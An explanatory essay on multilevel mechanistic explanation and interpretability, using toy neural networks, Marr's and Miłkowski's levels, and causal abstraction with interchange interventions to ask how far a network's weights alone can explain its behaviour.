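# Multilevel Mechanistic Explanation and the Limits of Explaining Neural Networks from Their Weights

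## What is a multilevel mechanistic explanation?

A mechanistic explanation shows how a system does something by describing the system's parts, what each part does and how the parts fit together. Biologists explain heartbeats and nerve signals this way. A mechanistic explanation is multilevel when it also explains some of the parts in terms of their own parts, or describes what the whole system contributes to a larger one.

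Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, looks for explanations of this kind inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition. Researchers work mostly with a network's weights, a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. How much a person can explain from the weights depends on what else contributes to the network's behaviour. A network small enough to work out on paper shows most of the factors involved.

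### One pass through a small network

A neural network consists of units, each holding a number, and connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training is an automatic procedure that runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights after each batch until the outputs are good enough. Before training, engineers choose the architecture, the fixed plan of operations that use the weights. It specifies how many units there are, which connect to which, and what arithmetic each one does.

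For example, a network might have two inputs, two middle units and one output. Each middle unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, and all four weights are 1. The second middle unit then adds −1. This offset is usually called a bias, but it counts as a weight here. The architecture then changes any negative total in a middle unit to zero. The output unit adds the first middle unit's value times 1 to the second's value times −2. The network therefore has seven weights: four 1s, the −1, and the output unit's 1 and −2.

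| Inputs | First middle unit | Second middle unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 (up from −1) | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end works the same way, because flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on.

The two middle columns show activations, the values that a network's units take while it processes a particular input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. A large language model works the same way, but it has billions of weights and many layers of units, and it outputs a score for each possible next piece of text.

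### What counts as a mechanism

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding or pushing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this definition among the three most cited characterisations.

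Their worked example is a nerve cell. At rest, the fluid inside the cell is about 70 thousandths of a volt more negative than the fluid outside. Protein channels in the cell's membrane each have a corkscrew-shaped section that carries positive charges. When a change in voltage spreads along the cell and reaches a channel, it repels these charges, and the corkscrew rotates and opens a pore. The protein bends, which moves a hairpin-shaped piece into the pore, and the pattern of charges on the hairpin selectively lets sodium through. Positive sodium ions flow in, and the inside of the cell becomes less negative and eventually positive.

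Each step describes a thing and something it does, and each makes the next one intelligible. If nobody could say how the corkscrew's rotation led to an open pore, the explanation would be incomplete at that point. Machamer and colleagues also distinguish a mechanism's inputs from its set-up, the conditions that must be in place before it runs. The channel's shape, the charges on it and the surrounding temperature belong to the set-up. A network's weights are likewise part of its set-up.

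In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen similarly define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its component parts, their operations and their organisation. They worry that talk of start and finish makes every mechanism sound linear, when mechanisms inside larger mechanisms respond continuously to their surroundings. They also insist that people, not mechanisms, do the explaining, using descriptions, diagrams and models. On this view, even a complete file of weights is not yet an explanation, just as a nerve cell in a dish is not.

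Both definitions require organisation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses however they are arranged, with a mantle clock, whose parts cannot be interchanged. The small network is like the clock. If its last two weights are swapped, so that the output unit uses −2 and then 1, inputs of 1 and 0 give −2 and the light no longer works, even though the seven numbers are the same.

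A request for a mechanism can mean two things, which the encyclopedia distinguishes with an example from memory research. The answer to "How do children develop the capacity for episodic recall?" is a causal history, in this case the growth of certain brain regions and the exchanges between parent and child. The answer to "How do human beings encode episodic memories?" describes the working parts of a capacity that people already have. A trained network's history consists of its training examples, the measure of success used in training and the random numbers it started from. Its parts are its current units and weights. If somebody typed the seven weights above into a computer by hand, it would be false to say that training had produced them, but the account of how the network gets from two inputs to the right output would stay the same. Explaining a network from its weights means giving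 the second kind of explanation.

### Two senses of "level"

Philosophers and scientists use the word "level" for several unrelated things, and two of them matter here.

*Levels* (Craver, 2015) defines levels of mechanisms in terms of components. One activity is at a lower level than another if and only if it is a component of the other, which means that it takes place within the larger activity and contributes to it. The opening of a sodium channel is a component of the voltage change in the cell. That voltage change is a component of the signalling between one cell and the next, which in turn is a component of most of what a brain does. A part that doesn't contribute to the activity is not a component of it. In Craver's example, a pool player's arm muscles are components of his winning shot but his hair is not, although both are parts of him.

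Levels in this sense are local, meaning that they are defined only within a particular mechanism. A puffin's heart is at a lower level than the puffin, but it is neither above nor below an elephant, because it is not part of an elephant. So there is no single hierarchy of levels that covers everything in nature, or even everything in a computer. Within a network, one unit's activity may be a component of what a group of units does, and the group's activity may be a component of how the model answers a question. The transistors that do the unit's arithmetic are at a lower level than the unit.

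Machamer and colleagues observe that explanations in every field stop, or "bottom out", at some level. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, though a particular problem might force them to go on to the quantum physics of chemical bonds. People who study neural networks mostly stop at the arithmetic of the units. This is reasonable, but it assumes that nothing below the arithmetic makes a difference to what they want to explain.

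Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that explaining a mechanism requires finding both its parts and the outside conditions under which it runs. Yeast cells, for example, ferment only when glucose and a molecule called ADP are available and oxygen is not. Such conditions often turn out to be a larger mechanism, so the explanation can extend to the level above. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein gives two reasons why recent philosophers call mechanistic explanation multilevel and deny that it is reductive. The larger system can change what the mechanism inside it does, and organised parts behave differently from the same parts in isolation.

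The second sense comes from David Marr, who worked on computer models of vision. His book *Vision* (1982) sets out three levels, each a question about the same system, and introduces them with the example of a supermarket cash register.

The cash register adds, and Marr explains why by starting from what we expect when we shop. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should stay the same if the goods reach the cashier in a different order, or if the customer sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer's spending at zero. These conditions provably define addition, so a register that multiplied prices would be unsuitable.

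Adding numbers requires choosing a way to write them and a procedure that suits the notation. With ordinary decimal numerals, the usual procedure adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. Roman numerals would need a different, much more awkward procedure.

An explanation can also describe the material in which the steps take place. A child adding on paper and the wires and transistors of a cash register may follow the same procedure. Marr's more extreme example is a machine that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe and is built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

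The staircase light shows that the three answers are only loosely connected. The small network computes whether exactly one input is on, because people want to work the light from both ends of the stairs. Its steps are two sums, a cut-off at zero and a subtraction, and they run equally well on a chip or in a reader's head. Real staircases do the same job with two switches and some cable, without arithmetic. To find the reason for the computation, one has to look at the stairs, because it is not in the seven weights.

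Craver warns against confusing the two senses of "level". Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same whole system, whereas Craver's relate a whole to its parts, as when a sodium channel is part of something larger. The carrying procedure is not a part of addition in this sense, so asking for the steps by which a register adds is still asking about the whole register.

### What interpretability researchers look for

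Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes the field as the search for the mechanisms by which a trained model works, though the definition is disputed and some people reserve the name for one research community. Reading the weights is only a first step. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that one could in principle write out an entire language model as a single formula and still not explain why it behaves as it does in a given case. Researchers therefore run the network and intervene, setting some part to a chosen value to see what changes. In the small network, if the second middle unit is held at 0 when both inputs are 1, the output is 2 instead of 0. The other three rows of the table do not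 change, because the unit was already at 0. The unit's job is therefore to cancel the output when both inputs are on. This is not plain from the list of weights alone, and knowing it lets us predict what will happen if the unit fails.

### What has to be fixed before the behaviour is

A model's behaviour depends on five things, and explanations differ in how many of them they use.

1. The weights. In the example these are the seven numbers.
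2. The architecture and the code that runs it. Drop the rule that changes negative totals to zero, keep all seven weights, and the outputs for the four rows of the table become 2, 1, 1 and 0. For a language model the code also cuts the incoming text into pieces and picks each next piece from the scores that the network puts out, often partly at random.
3. The inputs. For a chatbot this means all the text so far, including any instructions that the company running it has placed ahead of the user's question.
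4. The number format and the machine. Computers keep a limited number of digits. Engineers often store weights in a coarser format to save memory and time, which they call quantization. Rounded to the nearest whole number, a weight of 0.4 becomes 0 and its connection disappears. Machines can also differ in the order in which they add long rows of numbers, and with rounding at each step the order can alter the last digits of the sum.
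5. The environment. For the small network this is a staircase with two switches and a lamp. For a language model it includes the people who write to it and the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.

The first four, with any random draws counted as part of the code, determine the result of a single pass. The environment determines which inputs come next and what effect an output has. For example, the same 1 that lights a staircase could set off an alarm if it were wired to one. The machine and the environment roughly match the levels that the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski places below and above the computational process.

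"From weights alone" can therefore mean two things. In the strict sense, it means from the numbers only, with no account of what to do with them. Hardly anybody attempts this. Seven bare numbers do not even determine how many units a network has, although real weight files usually come with labels and table sizes that reveal much of the architecture. In the loose sense, it means from the weights together with the architecture and the code. Researchers who explain a network in this sense may still run it on inputs they choose, but their explanation does not use facts about the chip, the number format or where people use the model. From here on, "from weights alone" has the loose sense unless marked "strict".

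## Which levels does a computational explanation cover?

A computational explanation describes which computation a system carries out and by what steps. The table of sums for the staircase light is a small example. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski argues that such explanations cover only the middle of three levels, and that the hardware below and the environment above need other kinds of explanation. He starts from the mechanistic account of computation, a theory about what makes something a computer.

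### What makes a mechanism a computer

Calculators and stomachs are both mechanisms whose parts work together, but only calculators compute. *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, 2007) defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings, and sometimes also from its internal states, by a general rule. A string is an ordered sequence of items from a fixed set, such as 0s and 1s. The rule must hold for all the relevant strings, and the output must depend on which items went in and in what order. Food does not enter a stomach as a string, and Piccinini counts digestion, hurricanes and planetary systems as clear cases of things that do not compute.

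"Function" here means what something is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. A device can fail to perform its function, which allows for miscomputation. If a calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, we want to say that it is adding and got the sum wrong. If we ignored its function, we could just as well say that it is correctly following some odd rule on which 2 + 2 makes 5. Piccinini kept this requirement in his 2015 book *Physical Computation*, where, according to *Review of Physical Computation*, he defines a computing system as a mechanism whose "teleological function" is to perform a physical computation.

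In a chip, a digit is usually a voltage. A logic gate, the smallest computing part, takes one or two digits and outputs another by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Voltages vary a little, but the gate responds the same way to every voltage close enough to the value labelled 1, so small differences do not affect the result.

Piccinini explains what a computer can do by dividing it into parts in stages. The computer consists of processors, memory and input and output devices, which are made of circuits, which are made of gates. At each stage, smaller computations explain a larger one. For example, a circuit adds two four-digit binary numbers by adding one pair of digits at a time and carrying into the next pair. The gates have to be synchronized, because a carry that arrives late has no effect on the sum. The gate is the last stage because its operation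 can't be split into simpler computations. An engineer can explain how a gate works by describing transistors and currents, but that explanation doesn't involve computation.

### Miłkowski's three levels

Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, divides a computing mechanism into three levels taken from Craver. The isolated level is the computational process by itself, meaning the mechanism's parts and how they interact. In the staircase network these are the units and their sums. The contextual level is the environment in which the mechanism works and the role it plays there. Miłkowski's example is a small computer whose role is to control a missile. The constitutive level is the hardware, the physical structures that carry out the computation. Unlike Marr's levels, these three levels relate parts to wholes.

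An abstract description of the computation, such as a program, matches the machine's causes and effects step by step only at the isolated level. Real machines have many causal features that are not part of any program. Miłkowski imagines a simple machine that reads a letter on a paper tape and replaces T with F and F with T. Its reading head is so worn that it tears the paper. We could predict from the program at most that the answer will be wrong. We need to know about the head and the paper to predict that the tape will tear.

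Speed also depends on the hardware. Miłkowski points out in *Computational Mechanisms and Models of Computation* that explaining why a laptop takes a certain time to work out a million digits of π requires facts such as the clock speed of its processor. Psychologists rely on the same connection when they use reaction times as evidence of which of two procedures people follow, since both procedures may always give the same answers.

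### The argument that anything computes anything

Miłkowski also needs the hardware level to answer the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that almost any object carries out almost any computation. If they are right, we learn nothing about a brain or a chip from the fact that it runs a certain program, because a wall runs that program too.

Suppose a program switches a lamp on, off, on and off again, once a minute, and a stone warming in the sun measures 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees in four successive minutes.

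1. Assume that an object carries out a computation if we can pair the computation's states with the object's physical states so that both occur in the same order.
2. Assume that we may pair them however we like.
3. A physical object goes through as many states as we need, because quantities like temperature vary continuously and a clock can divide any period into as many moments as we choose.
4. A computation may return to an earlier state, so we join physical states with "or". Let "on" be 20.1 or 20.3 degrees, and let "off" be 20.2 or 20.4.
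5. The stone then goes on, off, on, off. By the first assumption, it has run the lamp program. The same trick works for other objects and other programs.

Putnam published a proof of this kind in 1988 for simple machines that take no input. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that the proof extends easily to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Searle argued in 1992 that for any program, a sufficiently complex object such as a wall has some description under which it runs that program.

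Piccinini accepts that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and rejects the assumptions for that reason. Engineers use evidence to find out which computations a device performs, and neuroscientists do the same with brains. They could not do this if all pairings were equally good.

The philosopher David Chalmers tightened the first assumption by requiring the paired physical states to cause one another in the way that the computation specifies, including in cases that never arise. Suppose the lamp program also has a button that keeps the lamp on, and nobody presses it during the four minutes. The stone still matches everything that happened, but it has nothing that works like the button, so it doesn't match what would have happened if somebody had pressed it.

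Miłkowski largely agrees with Chalmers, but adds a rule. Any part that the computational description mentions must also appear at the hardware level, and there we must identify it "independently of their computational roles". A physicist's description of the stone includes its temperatures, but it doesn't group 20.1 and 20.3 degrees into a single state. The only reason to group them is that the program has a state that occurs twice. Adding the group to the physical description would break the rule, because we would be using the program to decide what the stone's states are.

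Chips also group physical states, since many slightly different voltages all count as 1, but a gate responds alike to all of them. An electrical engineer could discover this by measuring the gate, without knowing what program the chip was running. The rule therefore excludes the stone but not the chip. It does not always give a single answer, because some circuits allow more than one physically sensible grouping, and a gate can then compute different functions in different settings.

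### The mousetrap, and where computational explanation stops

A mousetrap passes the hardware test because it is either set or sprung, a mouse takes it from one state to the other, and its spring and catch are real, identifiable parts. The mathematics that describes it also describes a very simple computing device. Shagrir (2014), in his review of *Explaining the Computational Mind*, quotes Miłkowski's answer that the mousetrap's surroundings, and its job in them, settle whether it is a computer. In a kitchen it catches mice, but if somebody built a counting machine out of mousetraps and read each sprung trap as a 1, the same traps would have a different role.

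Miłkowski uses all three levels to decide whether something computes, but he assigns computational explanation to only one of them, the isolated level. So it does not fully explain how a computing mechanism is embedded in its environment or how it is physically realised. *Explaining the computational mind* (Miłkowski, 2013) defends the view that the mind is computational, but in his summary of the book Miłkowski writes that "no purely computational explanation of a physical process will ever be complete".

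The part of this conclusion about hardware follows from his reply to Putnam and Searle. If we have to identify the physical parts in non-computational terms, then something about them needs a physical or biological explanation. The part about the environment comes from cases like the mousetrap, where the mechanism's role depends on things outside it.

Miłkowski does not think this makes computational explanation dispensable. He recommends explanatory pluralism, which accepts other causal explanations alongside it. In his chapter *Limits of Computational Explanation of Cognition*, he acknowledges the drawback of giving up the traditional thesis that cognition is independent of the details of its implementation.

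### Shagrir's objections

The philosopher Oron Shagrir thinks that Miłkowski has not yet said what separates computers from other things. One of Miłkowski's main examples is a model of path integration, in which rats keep track of where they are by adding up their movements. The model describes the rat's neurons with equations for continuous change. Physicists use the same kind of equations to describe the particles in a magnet, yet nobody says that the magnet computes its temperature. Both systems have real physical parts, so the rule about hardware doesn't distinguish them.

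Shagrir favours an answer based on meaning: the rat's brain carries information about the rat's surroundings, whereas the magnet's particles carry no such information about energy levels. Miłkowski's notion of information can't distinguish the two cases, because anything with at least two possible states can carry it, so he has to appeal to the environment instead. Shagrir agrees that the environment is the right place to look, but points out that almost everything has an environment and most things do not compute. Miłkowski must therefore explain which relations to the environment matter, without appealing to meaning.

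Miłkowski requires the parts of a mechanism to be functional, so he could answer that the rat's neurons have a function and the magnet has none. But mousetraps also have functions, so he would still have to say what makes a function computational.

Shagrir's other objection concerns explanation and challenges the core of Miłkowski's conclusion. Marr called his top level, which covers why a cash register should add, the computational level. Shagrir places it roughly where Miłkowski places the contextual level, and he holds that it explains something. A rat that runs at 20 centimetres a second for three seconds ends up 60 centimetres away. Position is related to velocity by integration (adding up many small movements), so a brain that integrates velocity gets the position right. This explains why integration suits the task, which a list of the neurons and their connections would not explain.

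According to Shagrir, Miłkowski objects that Marr's top level is merely an analysis of the task, and that facts about the environment are not fixed by facts inside the system, since two identical mechanisms could sit in different surroundings. Shagrir replies that more constraints between the levels would repair the first problem. He accepts the second point and thinks it makes Marr's proposal more interesting. Marr's top level describes how the whole mechanism fits the world in which the creature lives, rather than a further layer of parts.

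Other philosophers support this reading of Marr. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, argue that philosophers have overlooked his emphasis on both what is computed and why. Rusanen and Lappi, in *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, say that explanation can also run from the top down. For example, one good explanation of why the cells in a cluster of neurons are wired together in a particular pattern is that the pattern computes a quantity the task requires. Some mechanists resist this. Harbecke and Shagrir (2018), in *The Role of the Contextual Level in Computational Explanations*, describe a view on which the context at most helps to specify what needs explaining and is not part of the explanation itself.

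Part of this dispute is about the word "computational". Miłkowski accepts that the environment matters and that we can explain things by referring to it, but he denies that such an explanation is purely computational. Whatever we call the explanation, Shagrir is right that the facts about velocity and position tell us why the rat's brain computes this function rather than another, so they explain something about the computation and not only about its surroundings. Miłkowski is still right that we can't get these facts by tracing the steps of the computation. On both views, finding out how a neural network's units compute a function does not tell us why that function is a good one for the job.

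### The three levels of a language model

Miłkowski's book predates large language models, so the placements below apply his criteria to a case he did not consider. A deployed model is one that people are using, for instance through a chatbot.

| Part of the deployed model | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users, the tools and files the model can reach, the purpose it serves | Contextual | They make up its surroundings and its role |
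| System prompt: instructions that the company places before the user's text | **Doubtful:** contextual or isolated | The company sets the role with it, but the network receives it as input |
| Tokenizer: the program that cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number | **Doubtful:** contextual or isolated | It computes, but outside the network |
| Architecture, weights and activations | Isolated | They are the parts and steps of the computation |
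| Number format | **Doubtful:** isolated or hardware | Rounding is a step in the arithmetic, but engineers choose the format to suit the machine |
| Chips, memory cells, power supply | Hardware | They physically carry out or support the computation |

The tokenizer is a processing part, because the text that reaches it already consists of digits, which it rewrites by a rule. It resembles what Piccinini calls an input device, but an input device, such as a keyboard, turns outside stimuli into strings of digits. The tokenizer belongs to the isolated level if we ask how the whole program turns a message into a reply, and to the network's surroundings if we ask how the network scores the next piece of text.

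In a passage from his 2015 book, quoted in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, Piccinini limits the relevant surroundings to input and output devices, such as a keyboard and the signals it passes on. These surroundings would include a tokenizer and, as input, the words of a system prompt, but not the company's reasons for writing the prompt.

The number format is harder to place because the answer depends on how we describe the computation. If the description is only "multiply the input by 0.4", then storing 0.4 as 0 is a flaw in how the machine carries out the instruction. If the description is "round each weight to the nearest whole number, then multiply", the rounding is one of the steps. Miłkowski discusses a similar problem with programs written in C++. A compiler translates them for the machine, and some of the programmer's variables may have no identifiable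 counterpart in the result. He concludes that the C++ text does not describe the running machine's own operations. By the same standard, a description of a network that leaves out the rounding does not quite describe what the machine does.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A computational explanation of a network does not explain the hardware, but the hardware can have a computational explanation of its own. In the staircase network, for example, the output unit multiplies a value by −2, and the explanation of the network doesn't cover how the chip multiplies. But chips multiply using circuits that work on binary digits, and we can explain those circuits as computations, just as we can explain the circuit that adds four-digit numbers. In a discussion on The Brains Blog's *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini says that computing mechanisms generally consist of smaller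 computing mechanisms, down to the primitive ones. Computational explanation can therefore continue well below a network's units, until it reaches those primitive mechanisms.

Miłkowski's definition allows for this, because his hardware level is the lowest level in a given analysis. He gives the example of a modern laptop that imitates an old Macintosh, which runs an old word processor. Directly beneath the imitated Macintosh is the program that imitates it. We can explain that program computationally, although an explanation of the word processor would not include it. His rule about identifying parts physically still applies, but the physical description may come several levels further down.

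The same is true above the network. A language model's scaffold is software, and so is any other model that sends it messages. An explanation of the network does not cover them, but a programmer can explain each as a computation. Other parts of the environment, such as the weather a user asks about, do not compute on Piccinini's account.

Miłkowski's argument about hardware therefore supports the claim that computational explanations always leave something unexplained, because the lowest layer of computation is made of parts that we have to describe physically. But some of what lies outside the isolated level can still be explained computationally. If a model gives a strange answer because of how the chip rounds its sums, an engineer can explain the answer by the rounding rule, which is a computational explanation at a lower level. If an overheated transistor caused the answer, the engineer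 has to explain it physically.

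## What shows that a network's weights carry out an algorithm?

An algorithm is a procedure for getting from inputs to an answer in definite steps, such as adding two numbers digit by digit and carrying. Interpretability researchers often claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. No algorithm is written out in the weights, so the claim needs evidence. The network's answers provide some, but different algorithms can give the same answers.

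Chalmers's reply to Putnam and Searle suggests also checking what the system would do in cases that never arise. Researchers can test such cases in a neural network by setting any unit to any value and running the rest. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use these interventions to make Chalmers's requirement exact. They rely on causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler causal model gives the same results as a detailed one under matching interventions.

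### An algorithm as a causal model

A causal model has variables, a set of possible values for each, and a rule for computing each variable's value from other variables. To run the model, we start with the variables that depend on no others and work forward until every variable has a value. To intervene, we replace one variable's rule with a fixed value and run the model again. Variables that depend on the fixed variable respond to its new value, while the variables that used to determine it no longer affect it.

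Geiger and colleagues take their example from a test that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Two identical shapes and two identical faces count as alike, and so do two different shapes and two different faces. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

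One algorithm for the task has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 agree and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The answer, C, is 1 if B1 and B2 agree. Logicians call this agreement test XNOR, so C is an XNOR of two XNORs. For the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and C is 0.

C is 1 exactly when an even number of inputs are 1. With four 0s, both pairs agree, so C is 1. Changing any single input flips one of the two Bs, which flips C.

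### A network with the same answers

A neural network is also a causal model. Its units are the variables, and its weights and architecture set the rules relating them. Geiger and colleagues built one for this task, choosing its weights by hand instead of training it. It has four inputs (x1 to x4), a first layer of four units (h1 to h4), a second layer of four (k1 to k4) and one output, y. Every unit after the inputs changes a negative total to zero (a rule called ReLU), as the staircase network's middle units did.

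The weights come in three grids, or matrices. W1 holds the weights from each input (row) to each first-layer unit (column):

| W1 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

W2 holds the weights from the first layer to the second:

| W2 | k1 | k2 | k3 | k4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
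| h2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| h3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

W3 holds the weights from k1, k2, k3 and k4 to the output: 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99.

The first two columns of W1 give h1 the total x1 − x2 and h2 the total x2 − x1. If the first two inputs agree, both totals are 0. If they disagree, one total is 1 and the other is −1, which ReLU changes to 0. So h1 and h2 are equal exactly when the first two inputs agree. We need both units to tell whether the inputs agree, since h1 is 0 for the inputs 0 and 0 but also for 0 and 1. Likewise, h3 and h4 are equal exactly when the last two inputs agree.

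The second layer compares the pairs. Let d1 be h1 + h2, which is 0 if the first pair of inputs agrees and 1 if it disagrees, and let d2 be h3 + h4. By W2, k1 is ReLU(d1 − d2) and k2 is ReLU(d2 − d1), so k1 + k2 is the size of the gap between d1 and d2. The other two units copy the sums: k3 is d1 and k4 is d2. The output is therefore

y = ReLU( |d1 − d2| − 0.99 × (d1 + d2) ).

Geiger and colleagues read the output as 1 if y is 0 or less, and as 0 otherwise. They print the last two entries of W3 as +0.99, but with that sign the example fails:

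| First pair | Second pair | y with −0.99 | y with +0.99 | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| agrees | disagrees | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0 |
| disagrees | agrees | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0 |
| disagrees | disagrees | 0 (up from −1.98) | 1.98 | 1 |

With the plus sign, the last row gives 1.98, which we would have to read as 0 although the algorithm's answer is 1. Four of the sixteen possible inputs fall in that row. With the minus sign, all sixteen outputs are correct, and y is 0.01 when exactly one pair disagrees and 0 otherwise. Coarse rounding of the weights could erase that difference.

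*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the longer paper from which the example comes, confirms the minus sign, since its output formula for a larger network on the same task subtracts both terms. The larger network also shows why the terms are there. With inputs of 0 and 1 they are unnecessary, because |d1 − d2| alone is already 0 or 1 in the right places. But the larger network receives shapes, each coded as two decimal numbers, and some shapes differ more than others. A square and a triangle differ by about 1.62 in total, and a pentagon and a triangle by about 1.30. The network has to treat these two pairs as alike, because both contain different shapes. Without the subtracted terms, the gap of 0.31 would make the output positive. Subtracting nearly the whole of 1.62 and 1.30 brings it back to 0.

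### The matching condition

To show that a network follows an algorithm's steps, and doesn't just give the same answers, we have to compare the internal workings of the two causal models. Since the models have different variables, we need a mapping between the two sets.

In this translation, each A is the corresponding input x. B1 is 1 if h1 and h2 are equal and 0 otherwise, and B2 depends on h3 and h4 in the same way. C is 1 if y is 0 or less. A second translation, for interventions, follows from the first. For example, setting h3 to 0 and h4 to 1 in the network corresponds to setting B2 to 0 in the algorithm, because h3 and h4 are unequal.

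Geiger and colleagues call the first translation τ (tau) and the second ω (omega). Writing L for the detailed model, H for the simpler one and i for an intervention on L, they require that

τ( Run( L with i ) ) = Run( H with ω(i) ).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. The two results must be equal for every intervention that ω covers. "Run" gives the values of all the variables, so B1 and B2 have to match as well as C. If the condition holds, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. It leaves out detail but correctly predicts the effects, at its own level, of every intervention that ω covers.

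Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe three ways of leaving out detail, and this example uses all three. The algorithm omits the variables in the second layer and merges h1 and h2 into one variable, B1. It also merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "disagree", even though they record which input was the 1.

### One intervention by hand

The most useful interventions set some of a network's units to the values they had in another run of the same network. We run the network on one input, the source, and record the values of certain units. Then we run it on a different input, the base, with those units set to the recorded values. This is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching.

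With 1, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 1, 1, 0, 1 as the source, we copy h3 and h4 from the source run into the base run.

| Run | h1, h2, h3, h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Source: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base with h3 and h4 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 (up from −1.98) | 1 |

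In the algorithm, B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and C is 0 on the base input. On the source input, B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. If we run the algorithm on the base input again with B2 set to its source value, B1 and B2 are both 0, so they agree and C is 1. The network's output also reads as 1.

Both inputs have an odd number of 1s, and the network outputs 0 for each. The intervention produces a different answer, as the algorithm predicts. In the intervened run, x3 and x4 still agree, but the rest of the network behaves as if they disagreed. This is good evidence that h3 and h4 store whether x3 and x4 agree, and that later units get this information from them.

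One success could be luck, but this network is small enough to check every case. In any run, each pair of first-layer units is set to (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and an interchange intervention can only bring in one of these settings. The second layer uses only the sums d1 and d2, so after any interchange the output depends only on whether each sum is 0 or 1. The earlier table covers those four cases, and all of them match. With sixteen inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for each pair of units, and 4,096 if the two pairs take their values from separate sources. For the network that receives shapes, which has 81 possible inputs, the latter number is 531,441. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code for the check.

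### Why matching answers are not enough

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second algorithm that gives the same answers as the first on all sixteen inputs. Its variable D1 is 1 if the first two inputs agree, but nothing uses D1. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2.

We can't choose between the two algorithms from answers alone. If the network followed the second one, with h1 and h2 corresponding to D1, then copying h1 and h2 from a source run into a base run would never change the answer. But it changes the answer whenever the first pair agrees in one run and disagrees in the other. The second algorithm therefore predicts all 16 of the network's answers correctly, but only 128 of the 256 intervention results.

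Another rival pairs the inputs differently, testing whether x1 agrees with x3 and x2 with x4. Its answers are also right on all sixteen inputs, since how we pair the inputs doesn't affect whether the number of 1s is even. But the hidden units can't be storing those comparisons. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set the whole first layer to 0, but x1 agrees with x3 only in the first case. To read the comparisons from the hidden units, we would have to give the same values two different meanings.

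Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues measure a proposed algorithm by its interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions on which it and the network give the same answer. If the source and base inputs are always the same, the interventions change nothing, and the measure becomes ordinary accuracy on answers. Testing answers is therefore a special case of testing interventions, and it leaves out every case in which the two inputs differ.

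The difference matters in practice because nobody can try every input to a language model, and people who rely on one want to know what it will do with inputs they haven't tried. Harding and her co-authors imagine a child who has passed the test with shapes and faces and also knows up from down. If the child follows the first algorithm, she should manage a version with shapes and arrows, because she only has to feed the arrows into the same comparison. Her correct answers on shapes and faces don't support that prediction by themselves, since she might have memorised them. The prediction also depends on the arrows reaching the part of the mechanism that stands for B2. An intervention test on the old inputs can't guarantee that they will, so the prediction still needs checking.

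### What the test used besides the weights

The network has 36 weights, counting the zeros, and the argument above needed several things that are not among them.

It needed the architecture, as the staircase network did. Without ReLU, the same 36 weights give an output of 0 for every input.

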